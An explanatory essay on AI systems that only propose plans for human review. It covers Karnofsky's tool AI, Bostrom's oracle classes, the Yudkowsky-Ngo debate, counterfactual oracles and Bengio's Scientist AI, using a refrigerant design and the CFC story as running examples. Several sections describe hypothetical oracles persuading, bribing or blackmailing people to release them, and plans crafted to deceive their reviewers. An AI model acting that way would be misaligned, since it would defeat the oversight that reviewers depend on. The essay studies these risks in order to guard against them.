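# AI-Proposed Plans and Designs Under Human Review

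## What does it mean for an AI system only to propose plans?

A plan-only system is an AI system whose only outputs are plans, designs or advice that people may carry out. It might draw up a delivery schedule, a course of treatment, the structure of a new molecule or a strategy for ending a war. In AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, the idea is appealing because it seems to let people use a very capable system without giving it any power to act. Some people therefore hope that a plan-only system would be safe however capable it became. Critics reply that the system would still change the world through the people who follow its plans, and that a plan worth having may have effects its reviewers cannot foresee.

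Any plan that is carried out involves three roles. The proposer produces the plan, the reviewer (a person or body) decides whether to go ahead with it, and the executor carries it out. One person often fills all three, as when a cook thinks up a dish, likes the idea and makes it. In building work, the roles usually belong to an architect, a planning office and a contractor. A plan-only system acts only as the proposer. If it also executes plans, it is no longer plan-only, even when a person approves every step.

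Suppose a maker of household refrigerators wants a new refrigerant, the fluid that takes up heat inside the cabinet and gives it off outside. The company asks an AI system for one that is cheap, nontoxic and nonflammable. The system returns a chemical structure, a method of making it, an estimated price per kilogram and predicted results for the usual toxicity and flammability tests. A committee of two chemists, a toxicologist, a fire engineer and a buyer reads the design and votes on it. If the committee approves, a chemical plant makes the fluid and the factory pumps it into compressors. If not, the fluid is not made.

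To find that design the system needs some form of plan search, which is any process that generates or compares possible plans and picks one by its predicted results. In a simple version, the system has a large set of candidate fluids, and for each candidate x it predicts a cost c(x), a toxicity t(x) and a flammability f(x). It then returns

the x with the lowest c(x), among those with t(x) ≤ T and f(x) ≤ F,

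where T and F are the highest toxicity and flammability that the company will accept. The two limits and the instruction to minimise cost make up the specification, an exact statement of what a design must and must not do. The formula has no term for what the fluid does to rubber seals, so two candidates that differ only in that respect rank equally. If the winner rots the seals, the rot is a side effect: a result of the plan that was not part of what the company asked for.

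A system can plan without doing anything in the world. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith calls a system an "agentic planner" if it uses a model of the world to select and execute plans in pursuit of objectives. He does not require that it be able to take any particular kinds of action, so a system that can only answer questions may still count as an agent.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

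The best-known version of the proposal came from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. In 2011, while assessing the Singularity Institute, a small research group that worried about superintelligent machines, he talked to one of its supporters, Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) is an edited record of the call and the emails that followed.

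On the call, Karnofsky asked why a computer that could calculate the results of possible actions should not simply report them. Tallinn worried that the calculating might itself do damage, for instance if the machine turned the whole planet into computing hardware to produce or test its answer. Karnofsky replied with a two-line program. One line computes a prediction from a stock of data and a hypothetical action, and the other prints it. Neither line acquires hardware or rewrites code. His model was Google Maps, where the user enters a destination, the software shows a route, and the user adds a constraint or changes the destination, but the software never drives the car. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the phrase "tool mode" to Karnofsky's discussion of this conversation in July 2011, but notes that someone had probably proposed the idea before.

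In May 2012 Karnofsky explained the idea in detail on the forum LessWrong, in a critique of the Singularity Institute. He compared an agent with a tool, both of which calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation for its user, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way and which other actions also score well. In the refrigerant case, A is the choice of a fluid, P rewards low cost within the two limits, and D is the chemical data the system holds. An agent would place an order with a chemical plant, while a tool would write a few pages for the committee, with the runners-up at the end. How much those pages help depends on their transparency, meaning how well a reviewer can see a plan's steps, the reasons for them and their predicted results.

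Karnofsky thought this one change of instruction made a great difference. Neither of the tool's two steps tells the program to make P large in the world, so he considered it a category error to say that the program wants something. It might misinterpret a question and rank a bad option first, but its user has no reason to expect deliberate trickery. He distinguished this from "oracle AI", which in the discussions he had seen among the Institute's circle usually meant a hostile agent in a box that people hoped to force into answering. He also thought programmers could nearly always make the change, because almost all existing software allows it. IBM's Watson, which played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as well display its top candidate answers with a score beside each. He suspected that intelligence in general involves listing actions and scoring them before executing any, though he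 was not highly confident of this.

Some people had objected to Karnofsky that a program must gather data to score options well, and that gathering data is already a kind of action. He answered that a tool treats its data, D, as fixed, and can print a recommendation to collect more where that would help. Others had said that teams racing for power would build agents anyway. He accepted that they might, and concluded that the remedy was security against those teams.

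He claimed only that a general AI in tool mode would be "far more safe" than the same AI in agent mode, not that it would be harmless. In 2011 he had agreed with Tallinn that even his two-line predictor would be enormously dangerous if it were good enough, because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. He worried more about a person using it to take control of the world than about the program itself. Later writers have kept this caution but used the term more loosely. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a policy essay that opposes building superintelligence, uses "Tool AI" for any AI that remains a controllable instrument for human use. It likens such AI to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger, because a chainsaw is not safe but is not dangerous by nature.

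### Bostrom's four classes

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which sorts possible superintelligent systems into four "castes" called oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, summarises the first three in *Superintelligence 15*. A participant in the following week's discussion, *Superintelligence 16*, quotes Bostrom's definition of a tool. The right-hand column of the table below adds the point at which a person has a say.

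| Class | What the system does | When a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions and does nothing else | After each answer |
| Genie | Carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next | When giving the command |
| Sovereign | Acts on its own in the world, possibly towards long-range objectives | When switching it on |
| Tool | Varies with the use; its designers did not design it to exhibit goal-directed behaviour | At each use |

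A plan-only system is an oracle or tool that people ask what they should do to get a particular result. Bostrom also considers a genie with a preview, which describes what it is going to do so that its user can confirm or cancel. Such a genie would show the committee its proposed refrigerant and, if the committee voted yes, run the chemical plant itself. Until the vote, the committee could hardly tell the two systems apart. With a plan-only system, human workers would run the plant after the vote, which would give someone another chance to notice a problem.

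Bostrom thinks the classes differ little in what they could eventually bring about, since each can more or less imitate the others. An oracle, for example, can give its owner step-by-step instructions for whatever a genie would have done. The classes differ more in the precautions they allow. An oracle's owner can physically isolate it, whereas a genie needs some way to act on the world. An owner prepared to restrict a genie's physical access tightly might do better to give it none and ask it for blueprints. Even so, Bostrom finds the ranking of the classes by safety less obvious than it looks, partly because so much depends on the character of whoever controls the oracle.

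Grace suggests two scales on which to place the classes: how far a system pursues goals of its own, and how much say people keep while it runs. The definition of a plan-only system fixes its place on the scale of human say. It leaves the other scale open, and here opinions divide sharply. Grace reprints an old reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, to people who supposed that a question-answering AI would need no goals. Yudkowsky argued that it needs them to decide how to think, since it has to choose what to learn and then pick a good answer out of an enormous space of possible ones. (Whether it also acts on the world when people follow its answers is a further dispute.)

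Goals matter here because of instrumental convergence, the claim that the same means, such as resources, influence and staying in operation, serve very different goals. A system with the goal of inventing refrigerants and one with the goal of proving theorems would both do better with more computers and with nobody able to switch them off. Steve Omohundro argued along these lines in a 2008 paper, but Karnofsky objected that Omohundro had simply assumed that an AI would have goals. A true tool would escape the argument, but it is not clear how easily anyone could build one. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), even an oracle whose only goal is to minimise its future prediction error has an implicit incentive to control events so that they match its predictions, and to steer its users towards questions with more predictable answers.

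Some researchers have tried to design AI systems without goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors propose a "Scientist AI", a question-answering system that its developers would train to be non-agentic. They accept that its answers would still affect the world, because users would act on them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops the framework by dividing the system into a predictor, which must stay honest and non-agentic, and surrounding software, which may search databases or call other programs under explicit, audited rules.

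The stakes of the review depend on what people ask the system for. Some people would want a very capable plan-only system to plan what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, an action large enough to stop anyone from building an AI that destroys the world. A committee would then be voting on something much bigger than a refrigerant. At the other extreme, Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry on a website of explanatory articles about AI alignment, lists a system that could safely report whether a theorem has a proof in set theory, but nobody can see how to save the world with it.

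### People approving AI proposals today

Software engineers already review AI plans every day. A coding agent is an AI program that reads, writes and runs code, and several now have a plan mode. In Anthropic's training lesson *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, engineers begin in a mode where the agent, Claude Code, can read the existing code but not change it. The agent interviews the engineer and writes a plan, and the engineer corrects it before any code is written. In the older practice the lesson describes, the plan stayed in an engineer's head and reviewers saw nothing until the change was finished, when rework was slow. xAI's *Plan Mode* documents a similar arrangement and recommends it for unclear requirements and high-impact restructuring, but not for renames or obvious bug fixes.

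Laboratories separate the roles more. A model may suggest a molecule, but chemists decide whether to make it, and they learn its properties by measuring them. This is close to the refrigerant case. Coding agents differ because the agent that wrote the plan usually carries it out after approval, which makes them more like genies with a preview than plan-only systems.

Human review is also a setting that users can change. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in Manual mode Claude Code stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, while in auto mode a second model reviews the actions instead of the person. In the agent that xAI documents, one keyboard shortcut cycles from the normal mode to Plan, then to Auto where available, then to Always-approve. Tallinn pointed to this weakness in his 2011 emails. He wrote that a powerful predictor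 becomes an agent once somebody connects it to a trivial "master" program that keeps asking for the best next action and carries it out. His example was a program that repeatedly asks which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. *From AGI to ASI* also describes economic and practical pressure towards less human oversight.

### The hope at its strongest

People who put their hope in plan-only systems can answer that all this concerns arrangements in which somebody has removed the reviewer. With a reviewer in place, the system can only propose, however skilled it is. Even if it were a better chemist than the whole refrigerant committee, and nobody on the committee could follow how it found the compound, it could not make a gram of it. Its output would be a file. The committee could reject the file, ask for ten others, send the design to an independent laboratory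 or leave it in a drawer for five years. By rejecting it, they would lose only the use of a good idea.

A more capable system would write better proposals, but it would have no more authority than a weak one, because its designs would go ahead only if the committee approved them. If Karnofsky is right that a tool has no aim of its own to advance, the committee would be dealing with a source of sometimes mistaken suggestions rather than an opponent. People could also use the system without first solving the problem of giving a machine good values, since the voters' values would decide the outcome.

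## Does a system act on the world if people carry out its plans?

A design that stays in a drawer for five years has no effect on the world in that time. But the company paid for it in the hope of using it, and once a chemical plant starts making the fluid, the system's output has reached the world through a committee, a plant and a factory. In September 2021, Yudkowsky argued that having people carry out a system's output makes much less difference than people suppose.

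### The September 2021 exchange

Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, discussed in a text chat how hard it would be to make very capable AI safe. Ngo thought it might be safer to have an AI solve intellectual problems, such as proving theorems, than to have it achieve outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI brings about outcomes in the world, whatever the programmers call the task.

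Three days later, Ngo imagined a system that makes much better plans than any human but, instead of carrying them out, "just writes them down for humans to look at". Yudkowsky asked how the system would choose which plans to write down. If it chose them by their results, he did not see why it mattered that the output passed through people before reaching the machinery. He imagined a superintelligence that designs nanomachines (molecule-sized machines). Whether it sent DNA sequences straight to a laboratory that makes proteins from them, or people read the sequences and retyped them into an email to the laboratory, the laboratory would make the same proteins.

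Yudkowsky described a broken time machine to stop his listeners thinking about minds and motives. The machine has no thoughts and emits whichever output will lead to the most paperclips. Making paperclips is the field's stock example of a goal that nobody would want a machine to pursue without limit. If the output is a page of text, it might be a business plan, a forged letter or a recipe for a virus, whichever of all possible pages would lead to the most paperclips. Anyone who reads the page and acts on it helps to bring about that result. In Yudkowsky's view, the danger lies in how strongly a process selects outputs by their results, whatever goes on inside it.

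No real system could be as strong as the time machine, which, as Yudkowsky pointed out, could pick winning lottery numbers that no amount of intelligence could predict. More importantly here, the time machine selects pages by everything that follows from them, including any trick that works on the reader, while the refrigerant search does not rank a fluid higher because its description would fool a committee. Much of the disagreement between Ngo and Yudkowsky was about whether a much more capable planner would stay as narrow as the refrigerant search.

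Ngo described a planner that receives a situation and a goal and returns a plan for getting from one to the other. Its users give it a situation that nobody is actually in. The refrigerant system, for example, might get the details of an invented company and its factory. Ngo thought that making plans that would work in a described situation was different from trying to achieve something in one's own.

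Yudkowsky agreed that such a planner could exist and said it might be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". He doubted that ordinary training would produce it, since a system trained on hypothetical problems might not end up confined to them. He also thought that a plan able to kill or corrupt its operators in an imagined situation might do the same to real people who read it. And users could lose the whole safety advantage without changing the planner if they gave it an accurate description of the real world, as a company with real refrigerators to sell would.

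Soares remarked that some listeners would still see a difference, because the planner only describes plans that would work if somebody carried them out, while the system they feared carries out its plans itself. Yudkowsky agreed, but added that the planner was only one line of outer code away from the more frightening system. Tallinn had said much the same of his "master" program ten years before.

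Until someone writes that line, however, a person has to carry out the step. How much safety this adds depends on what the person does. In Yudkowsky's example, people only copy DNA sequences into an email, which adds none. A refrigerant committee can add some, because it reads the design, asks questions and sometimes refuses.

### Influence, agency, responsibility and risk

"Does the system act on the world?" can be a question about causal influence, agency, responsibility or risk, and the answers need not agree.

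A system's output has causal influence if a different output would have led to different events. If the committee approves the fluid the system proposed, the plant makes it, and if the system had proposed another, the plant might well have made that one instead. Yudkowsky is right about this, and his argument requires no assumption about the system's internal workings. But by this test, cookbooks and weather forecasts also have causal influence. The test shows that a plan-only system can do harm, but not how much.

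Agency concerns how a system selects its outputs. In a summary after his second conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo said that consequentialism, as they were using the term, requires both problem-solving skill and the use of that skill to choose actions that achieve goals. He wanted to distinguish an AI that has the skill and reports the best plan for a given scenario from one that also uses the skill to choose what to say to achieve its own goals.

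In his notes on the conversation, Soares argued that Yudkowsky was looking for the consequentialism in the plan rather than in the mind that produced it. He imagined a plan for a start-up that succeeds nearly every time anyone follows it. It would have to contain instructions for handling competitors and setbacks, perhaps including superhumanly good methods of finding a rival's psychological weak points. Soares found such a plan alarming whoever or whatever wrote it. His argument makes the author's agency less important than Ngo supposed, but still relevant. Unlike a mere calculator, an author with aims of its own has a reason to recommend whichever of two equally good refrigerants serves those aims.

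Courts often have to decide whether one person's act relieves another of blame. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré set out the common-law principle that a free, deliberate and informed act by a second person generally breaks the causal chain between the first person's act and the harm. In one of their examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken, and as the flames are about to die out, another man deliberately pours petrol on them. The forest burns down, and the second man is the one who caused the fire. If an ordinary breeze had revived the flames instead, the first man would still have been responsible.

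By this standard, a committee that approves a fluid knowing that it rots rubber seals is responsible for the leaks. But if the proposal gave a false toxicity figure, or if nobody on the committee could have worked out what the fluid would do, the approval was hardly informed, and the blame may fall on whoever built, sold or chose the system. Human approval therefore shifts responsibility least in the cases that most worry critics of plan-only systems. The doctrine determines who is liable for the leak but doesn't change the physical harm.

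### What a reviewer changes

Risk depends on how likely harm is and how bad it would be, and a reviewer can reduce it considerably. Suppose 1% of a system's proposed plans are harmful, and reviewers approve 10% of the harmful ones and 90% of the rest. Out of 10,000 plans, 100 are harmful, and reviewers approve 10 of those along with 8,910 harmless ones. About 0.11% of the approved plans are harmful, roughly a ninth of the original share.

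If h is the share of proposals that are harmful, a the share of harmful plans that reviewers approve and b the share of harmless plans that they approve, then

harmful share of approved plans = ha / (ha + (1 − h)b).

Everything the review contributes is in the ratio of a to b. The table keeps h at 1% and varies the other two. (All these rates are invented for illustration.)

| Review of 10,000 plans | Harmful plans approved | Harmless plans approved | Harmful share of approved plans |
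|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Passes 10% of harmful and 90% of harmless plans | 10 | 8,910 | 0.11% |
| Passes 90% of both | 90 | 8,910 | 1% |
| Passes 99% of harmful and 50% of harmless plans | 99 | 4,950 | 2% |

If reviewers pass harmful plans as often as good ones, 1% of the approved plans are still harmful, however carefully the reviewers read. Their review has the same effect as discarding a tenth of the plans at random. The last row is worse than no review because the reviewers approve harmful plans more often than sound ones. This could happen if, for instance, training rewarded the system for whatever reviewers approve.

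Even with good review, the risk of harm grows as people carry out more plans. If a company carries out 100 reviewed plans, each with an independent 0.11% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is about 11%, compared with about 63% without review. That risk might be acceptable for faulty refrigerators, but not if one harmful plan could kill millions of people.

Asking for more proposals can also weaken human review. The 10% figure applies to one review of one plan. If a system produces ten reworded versions of the same harmful plan, and each independently has a 10% chance of approval, the chance that reviewers approve at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A committee that keeps sending designs back until it likes one should therefore remember what it rejected and why.

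The same ratio helps explain a disagreement between Yudkowsky and Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research and commented on the exchange in November 2021. Shah thought that a system that states plans without executing them would not solve the problem, but would raise the level of intelligence at which the problem becomes fatal, because the plans would have to be complicated enough that the people executing them did not realise where they led. He thought it reasonably probable that this margin would last until AI could help with a pivotal act. Yudkowsky did not consider it a significant improvement. He argued that plans powerful enough to save the world in human hands would also be dangerous in human hands, and that plans too weak to do anything inhumanly large would be useless.

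In effect, Shah expects reviewers to keep catching harmful plans until some way past the point where the system becomes really useful, while Yudkowsky expects them to fail before that point. Neither gave a figure for a or b, and having a human make the decision does not determine either value. Shah's argument does show that Yudkowsky's rock example is too quick as a general reply. Many designs, such as new refrigerants, are more useful than a rock but fall short of a plan to save the world, and they would be worth having even if no system of this kind ever managed a pivotal act.

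### Answers that change the world by being read

The discussion so far has assumed that reviewers can read a plan without anything happening. That is often a fair assumption about a refrigerant but a poor one about forecasts, since people react to forecasts as soon as they see them. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the examples of share price forecasts, which guide traders and so move the market, and Zillow's house price estimates, which directly affect sale prices. Neither kind of model needs to have any aim concerning prices, so both are cases of causal influence without agency.

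People's responses to a prediction can make it come true or make it fail. A doctor who learns that a patient will probably develop a disease tries to prevent it, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that this is the purpose of such predictions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that somebody who asks an oracle about future risks wants self-defeating prophecies. An oracle built to give the most likely answer may instead word it in a way that brings the event about.

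*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers the worst case, an oracle of unlimited intelligence that people can access only through its answers. The paper assumes that at least one possible answer would eventually lead people to let the oracle out. If getting out brings the highest possible reward, an oracle that maximises reward will give that answer. It might persuade, bribe or blackmail people, or give an innocent-looking answer that eventually has the same effect.

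They proposed a "counterfactual oracle" to remove the incentive. The user asks for some quantity F that an automatic system can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months. Occasionally, with a small probability, an "erasure" takes place: nobody ever sees the answer, and the automatic system waits for the true value and rewards the oracle according to how close it came. The rest of the time the oracle shuts down with no reward, and only afterwards do people read what it answered. The reward is

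R = I × S(F, o),

where o is the answer, S is a score for accuracy, and I is 1 if there was an erasure and 0 if there was not. The score has to be one that honest estimates maximise. Minus the squared error will do: if F is equally likely to be 4 or 8, then an answer of 6 gives an expected squared error of 4, whereas an answer of 4 or of 8 gives 8. Since the oracle earns nothing in the cases where anybody reads it, an answer that manipulates readers brings it no reward. Its best policy is to give the expected value of F in a world where nobody sees the answer.

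Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, each company made a fixed profit. If the prediction became public, investors and customers reacted, and the company made 70% of its fixed profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company with a fixed profit of 6 therefore made 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. With training, the network's error fell to zero when its predictions were hidden but not when they were public, because it was predicting what the companies would make if nobody saw its predictions.

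By the same rule, if the network's makers corrected it on the public results instead, it would predict 7.8 after the first round, and the company would make 8.88. It would then predict 8.88, and the company would make about 9.5. Prediction and profit would keep rising towards 10.5, where they agree. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, meaning that the predictions are accurate about the future that results from people acting on them. A reviewer who compared forecasts with results at that point would find nothing wrong, even though the network's prediction had raised the profit by three quarters.

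The counterfactual oracle removes a motive but does not reduce the system's influence. People still read its answers in nearly every case, and a published 6 still turns into 7.8. The oracle is also awkward for proposing plans, since a plan is useful only if someone carries it out. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the question "will this medical treatment work" gets a useful answer only if somebody actually tests the treatment in the erased cases. A laboratory could do that for refrigerants, with a machine that makes and tests the hidden design, but it is hard to see how anyone could do it for a strategy to end a war.

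Their other proposal is a "low-bandwidth oracle", which may choose only from a short list of answers that people have already judged safe to hear. A committee could let it choose among ten known fluids but could not get a new compound from it. The restriction also weakens if people combine answers. If five bits (enough to pick one of 32 answers) is the most that anyone can safely hear, two oracles that supply five bits each can together pick out one of 1,024 answers, some of which may be dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke think the worst questions for this oracle are those where naming a possibility is enough to make it likely. In that case, they say, the oracle determines the outcome more than it describes it.

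### Bengio's Scientist AI

The Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* is a more thorough attempt to build a system that has influence but no agency. The paper divides agency into three "pillars", each of which comes in degrees: affordances (what a system can do), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence. It claims that an AI must have all three to pose loss-of-control risks, so removing one should prevent most of them. The Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals and very few affordances.

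It would have two parts. A world model would generate theories that explain the available observations, giving more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data well. An inference machine would then take a question X and a possible answer Y and return the probability of Y given X, averaged over all those theories. It would have no memory from one question to the next. In principle each question has a single correct probability, so the system could not choose among answers for their effect on the reader. By the paper's definition, a language model that has learned only to model human text is not goal-directed either, but developers usually train today's chatbots further to follow instructions and earn good ratings, which typically gives them goals. Restricting a chatbot to writing plans would not undo that training.

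The refrigerant company could get a design from a machine that returns only probabilities by writing a program to search through a million candidate fluids. For each fluid, the program would get the probability that it will pass the safety tests and sell for less than a certain price, then keep the fluid with the highest probability. The Scientist AI would not be searching for anything, but the program around it would, and it would choose the fluid for its predicted results. Yudkowsky's question about how the system chooses its plans would at least have a plain answer, in code that the company wrote and can read. That code would still not include the question about seals.

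Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent, even by accident, by connecting it to something like Tallinn's "master" program, or could have it help design a biological weapon. To guard against both, they propose using another copy of the system to estimate how likely a question or answer is to lead to harm and block it if the estimate exceeds a set limit. They add that technical measures alone cannot deal with these risks and that laws and treaties will also be needed.

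A committee would still be better off with such a machine than with an adviser that wanted its proposals to succeed. The committee could ask how likely the fluid is to damage rubber, plastics or the ozone layer, and would have no reason to suspect that the machine had adjusted its estimate to win approval. The machine would also average over theories. If two theories fit the data equally well, and one gives a 20% chance of a toxic by-product while the other gives none, it should answer 10%. A machine trained in the ordinary way might have settled on one theory and confidently answered 20% or zero.

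The answer to a performative question can affect the outcome it predicts, so more than one answer may be correct. Suppose a depositor asks how likely a bank is to fail by Friday, and the public will see the reply. A high estimate could prove accurate by starting a run on the bank, and a low one could prove accurate by keeping people calm. The question has no single answer until someone specifies who will hear it. Since the Scientist AI could answer hypothetical questions, its users could ask what would happen if nobody heard the answer. This is the counterfactual oracle's solution, and it has the same drawback, which is that the answer may no longer be accurate once people hear it.

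A deeper doubt is whether people can build a system this good at prediction without also giving it goals. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system trained until it succeeds at hard tasks will come to behave as if it wants things, because succeeding at them involves persistently getting around obstacles. If they are right, restricting such a system to advice would not remove that tendency. Bengio and his co-authors accept much of this worry about present methods, so they propose training for accurate probabilities rather than for success. They also acknowledge that a real neural network would only approximate the correct probabilities, and that researchers have so far tried the necessary methods only in particular domains, on theories short enough for networks much smaller than the leading models to write out.

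## Why would a useful plan have effects its reviewers cannot foresee?

Even an honest predictor answers only the questions people ask it. A committee reviewing a refrigerant can ask about its effect on rubber seals if someone thinks of them, but it cannot ask about an effect nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky argues that the most valuable plans will have results their reviewers cannot trace, so review will fail when people need it most.

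He made the case in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), which MIRI, as the Singularity Institute now calls itself, publishes on its website. The list has 43 numbered points about why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most kinds of mental work, to kill everyone if developers build it with anything like present methods. Items 28 to 30 bear on review. As a chain of premises, they run roughly as follows:

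1. People want a plan from the system because they could not have made it themselves. If the plan is for a pivotal act, it must use facts about the world that its reviewers do not know.
2. The plan takes effect through the real world, which is vast and which nobody fully understands, and the system that wrote it searched among options that people never considered.
3. Reviewers who lack the facts that the plan relies on cannot trace all its results.
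4. If they cannot trace all its results, they cannot tell by inspecting the plan whether it is safe.
5. So inspection cannot clear any plan strong enough to matter.

Yudkowsky argues that no "pivotal output of an AGI" is both "humanly checkable" and safe to use only after people have checked it. He adds that people could foresee every effect of an AI's plan only if the AI were much weaker than they are in that field. They could not do this, he says, even for the plan of a human opponent who was as clever as they were and wanted to fool them.

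The argument for the first premise is that if people already knew how to carry out the act, they could do it today without the AI. In the 2021 conversation, Ngo suggested that a system might give only a short, high-level plan. Yudkowsky answered that he could easily write a safe program of that kind, which would print an instruction to Ngo to go and save the world. The program would be both safe and useless because its plan took no work to find.

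In item 36, Yudkowsky gives the example of showing people in the thirteenth century a correct design for an air conditioner. They would not understand why cold air comes out, because the machine relies on physical laws they had never heard of. (A fluid gives off heat when it is compressed and takes up heat when it expands and evaporates.) He uses the example to argue that an AI could manipulate its operators by methods they would not understand even if they saw them, since people know little about how their own brains work. He concedes that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person in a field as simple as noughts and crosses. How much reviewers miss therefore depends on how well they understand the field as well as on how clever the planner is.

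### Four things a reviewer may be unable to do

The thirteenth-century reviewers could not have invented or explained the air conditioner. They could have stood in front of it on a hot day and felt that it worked, but they would have had no idea what else it might do. Inventing a design, explaining it, telling whether it works and foreseeing its other effects are different abilities, and the refrigerant committee might have some without the others.

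| Ability | What it takes | For the refrigerant committee |
|---|---|---|
| Invent the plan | Finding it among all the possible plans | Picking this fluid out of a million candidates |
| Explain why it works | Knowing the mechanism | Showing why the molecule boils at the right temperature and does not burn |
| Confirm that it works | Measuring the result people asked for | Running a refrigerator and reading the thermometer |
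| Rule out other effects | Knowing every effect that matters, wherever and whenever it occurs | Checking seals, lungs, soil, air and anything else the fluid might reach |

People can often confirm that something works without being able to explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane showed, in 1971, how it relieves pain and inflammation. Many students can explain a diesel engine that they could never have invented. The first three abilities matter less to safety than Yudkowsky's dilemma suggests. A company can use a fluid it could not have invented, and can even do without an explanation if the fluid plainly works. It would like to know that nothing else will go wrong, but it usually cannot.

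### Why harmlessness is harder to show than success

To confirm that the fluid works, the committee has to check one effect that it has already named. If a test refrigerator holds its contents at 4 °C for a month, the fluid can do what the company wanted. To confirm that the fluid is harmless, the committee would have to know that none of the fluid's effects does serious damage. Tests that find no damage can't establish this unless they cover every effect.

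The committee may need a great many tests to rule out even a harm it is looking for. Suppose the fluid makes a refrigerator catch fire with probability p. The chance of seeing no fire in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, the committee needs this chance to be at most 5%, which requires n of about 3/p. To rule out a fire rate of one in 10,000, the company would have to test about 30,000 refrigerators and see no fires. Showing that the fluid cools every time would take just as many tests, whereas showing that it can cool takes far fewer. These tests would still not reveal an effect that nobody was measuring.

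Reviewers can sometimes rule out many effects at once without listing them. A gram of a new fluid cannot do much damage to a city, whatever its chemistry, because there is so little of it. This reasoning requires a limit that holds even if the reviewers don't understand the design. It would fail for a virus, or for the self-replicating nanomachines in Yudkowsky's examples, because a gram of either could multiply.

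Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits how far reviewers can automate the checking of software. It shows that no program can always decide correctly whether any given program has a particular property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose the refrigerant plan includes software to run the chemical plant, and the company wants a checker that can decide whether any given program will ever open a certain valve. For any program P, an engineer could write a new program that runs P in isolation and opens the valve if and only if P finishes. The checker could then tell whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

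This rules out a perfect general-purpose checker, but the committee only has to judge the program in front of it, and people can prove a great deal about particular programs. A checker can also return "don't know", and a company that rejects every program with that result will lose some safe ones without accepting any that open the valve. The theorem applies to a student's code as much as a superintelligence's. It also assumes that the checker has a complete description of the program, whereas the refrigerant committee has to work without a complete description of the world in which people will use the fluid, because nobody has one.

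### Chlorofluorocarbons

Real engineers faced the refrigerant company's problem in the 1920s. According to Colby College, early refrigerators ran on ammonia, methyl chloride or sulfur dioxide, all of which are poisonous. General Motors, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, asked the chemist Thomas Midgley to find a nontoxic, nonflammable refrigerant.

Midgley did a plan search by hand. He went through the periodic table, ruled out elements whose compounds are not volatile enough, and noticed that among the rest flammability falls from left to right and toxicity from bottom to top. Both trends pointed to fluorine, and within days his team had made dichlorodifluoromethane, one of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. In 1930 he inhaled some in front of the American Chemical Society and breathed out over a candle, which went out, showing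 that the gas did not poison him and did not burn. The University of Iowa Libraries date its introduction as a refrigerant, under the name Freon, to the same year.

Hardly anything near the ground reacts with Freon, so whatever leaked out stayed in the air. Manufacturers later put CFCs in aerosol cans as well, which released them directly. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated in the journal *Nature* that the molecules would last for 40 to 150 years and drift up into the stratosphere, where ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. There the ultraviolet would break them apart and release chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in two steps:

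Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production.

Midgley's team had invented the fluid, knew why it cooled and had confirmed that it did, so they could do the first three things in the table but not the fourth. This makes the case more troubling in one way than the thirteenth-century air conditioner, because the team understood exactly how their design worked and still could not foresee what else it would do. The same property made Freon both useful and harmful. It reacted with almost nothing, so it was safe in a kitchen but also lasted long enough to reach the ozone.

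A better committee would probably not have foreseen the damage Freon did to the ozone layer. Scientists had known since 1913 that the upper atmosphere contained ozone, but nobody in 1930 knew that chlorine could destroy it in this way, and nobody could measure traces of CFCs in open air until decades later. Selling Freon a few refrigerators at a time would not have given a warning either, because the harm took so long to show.

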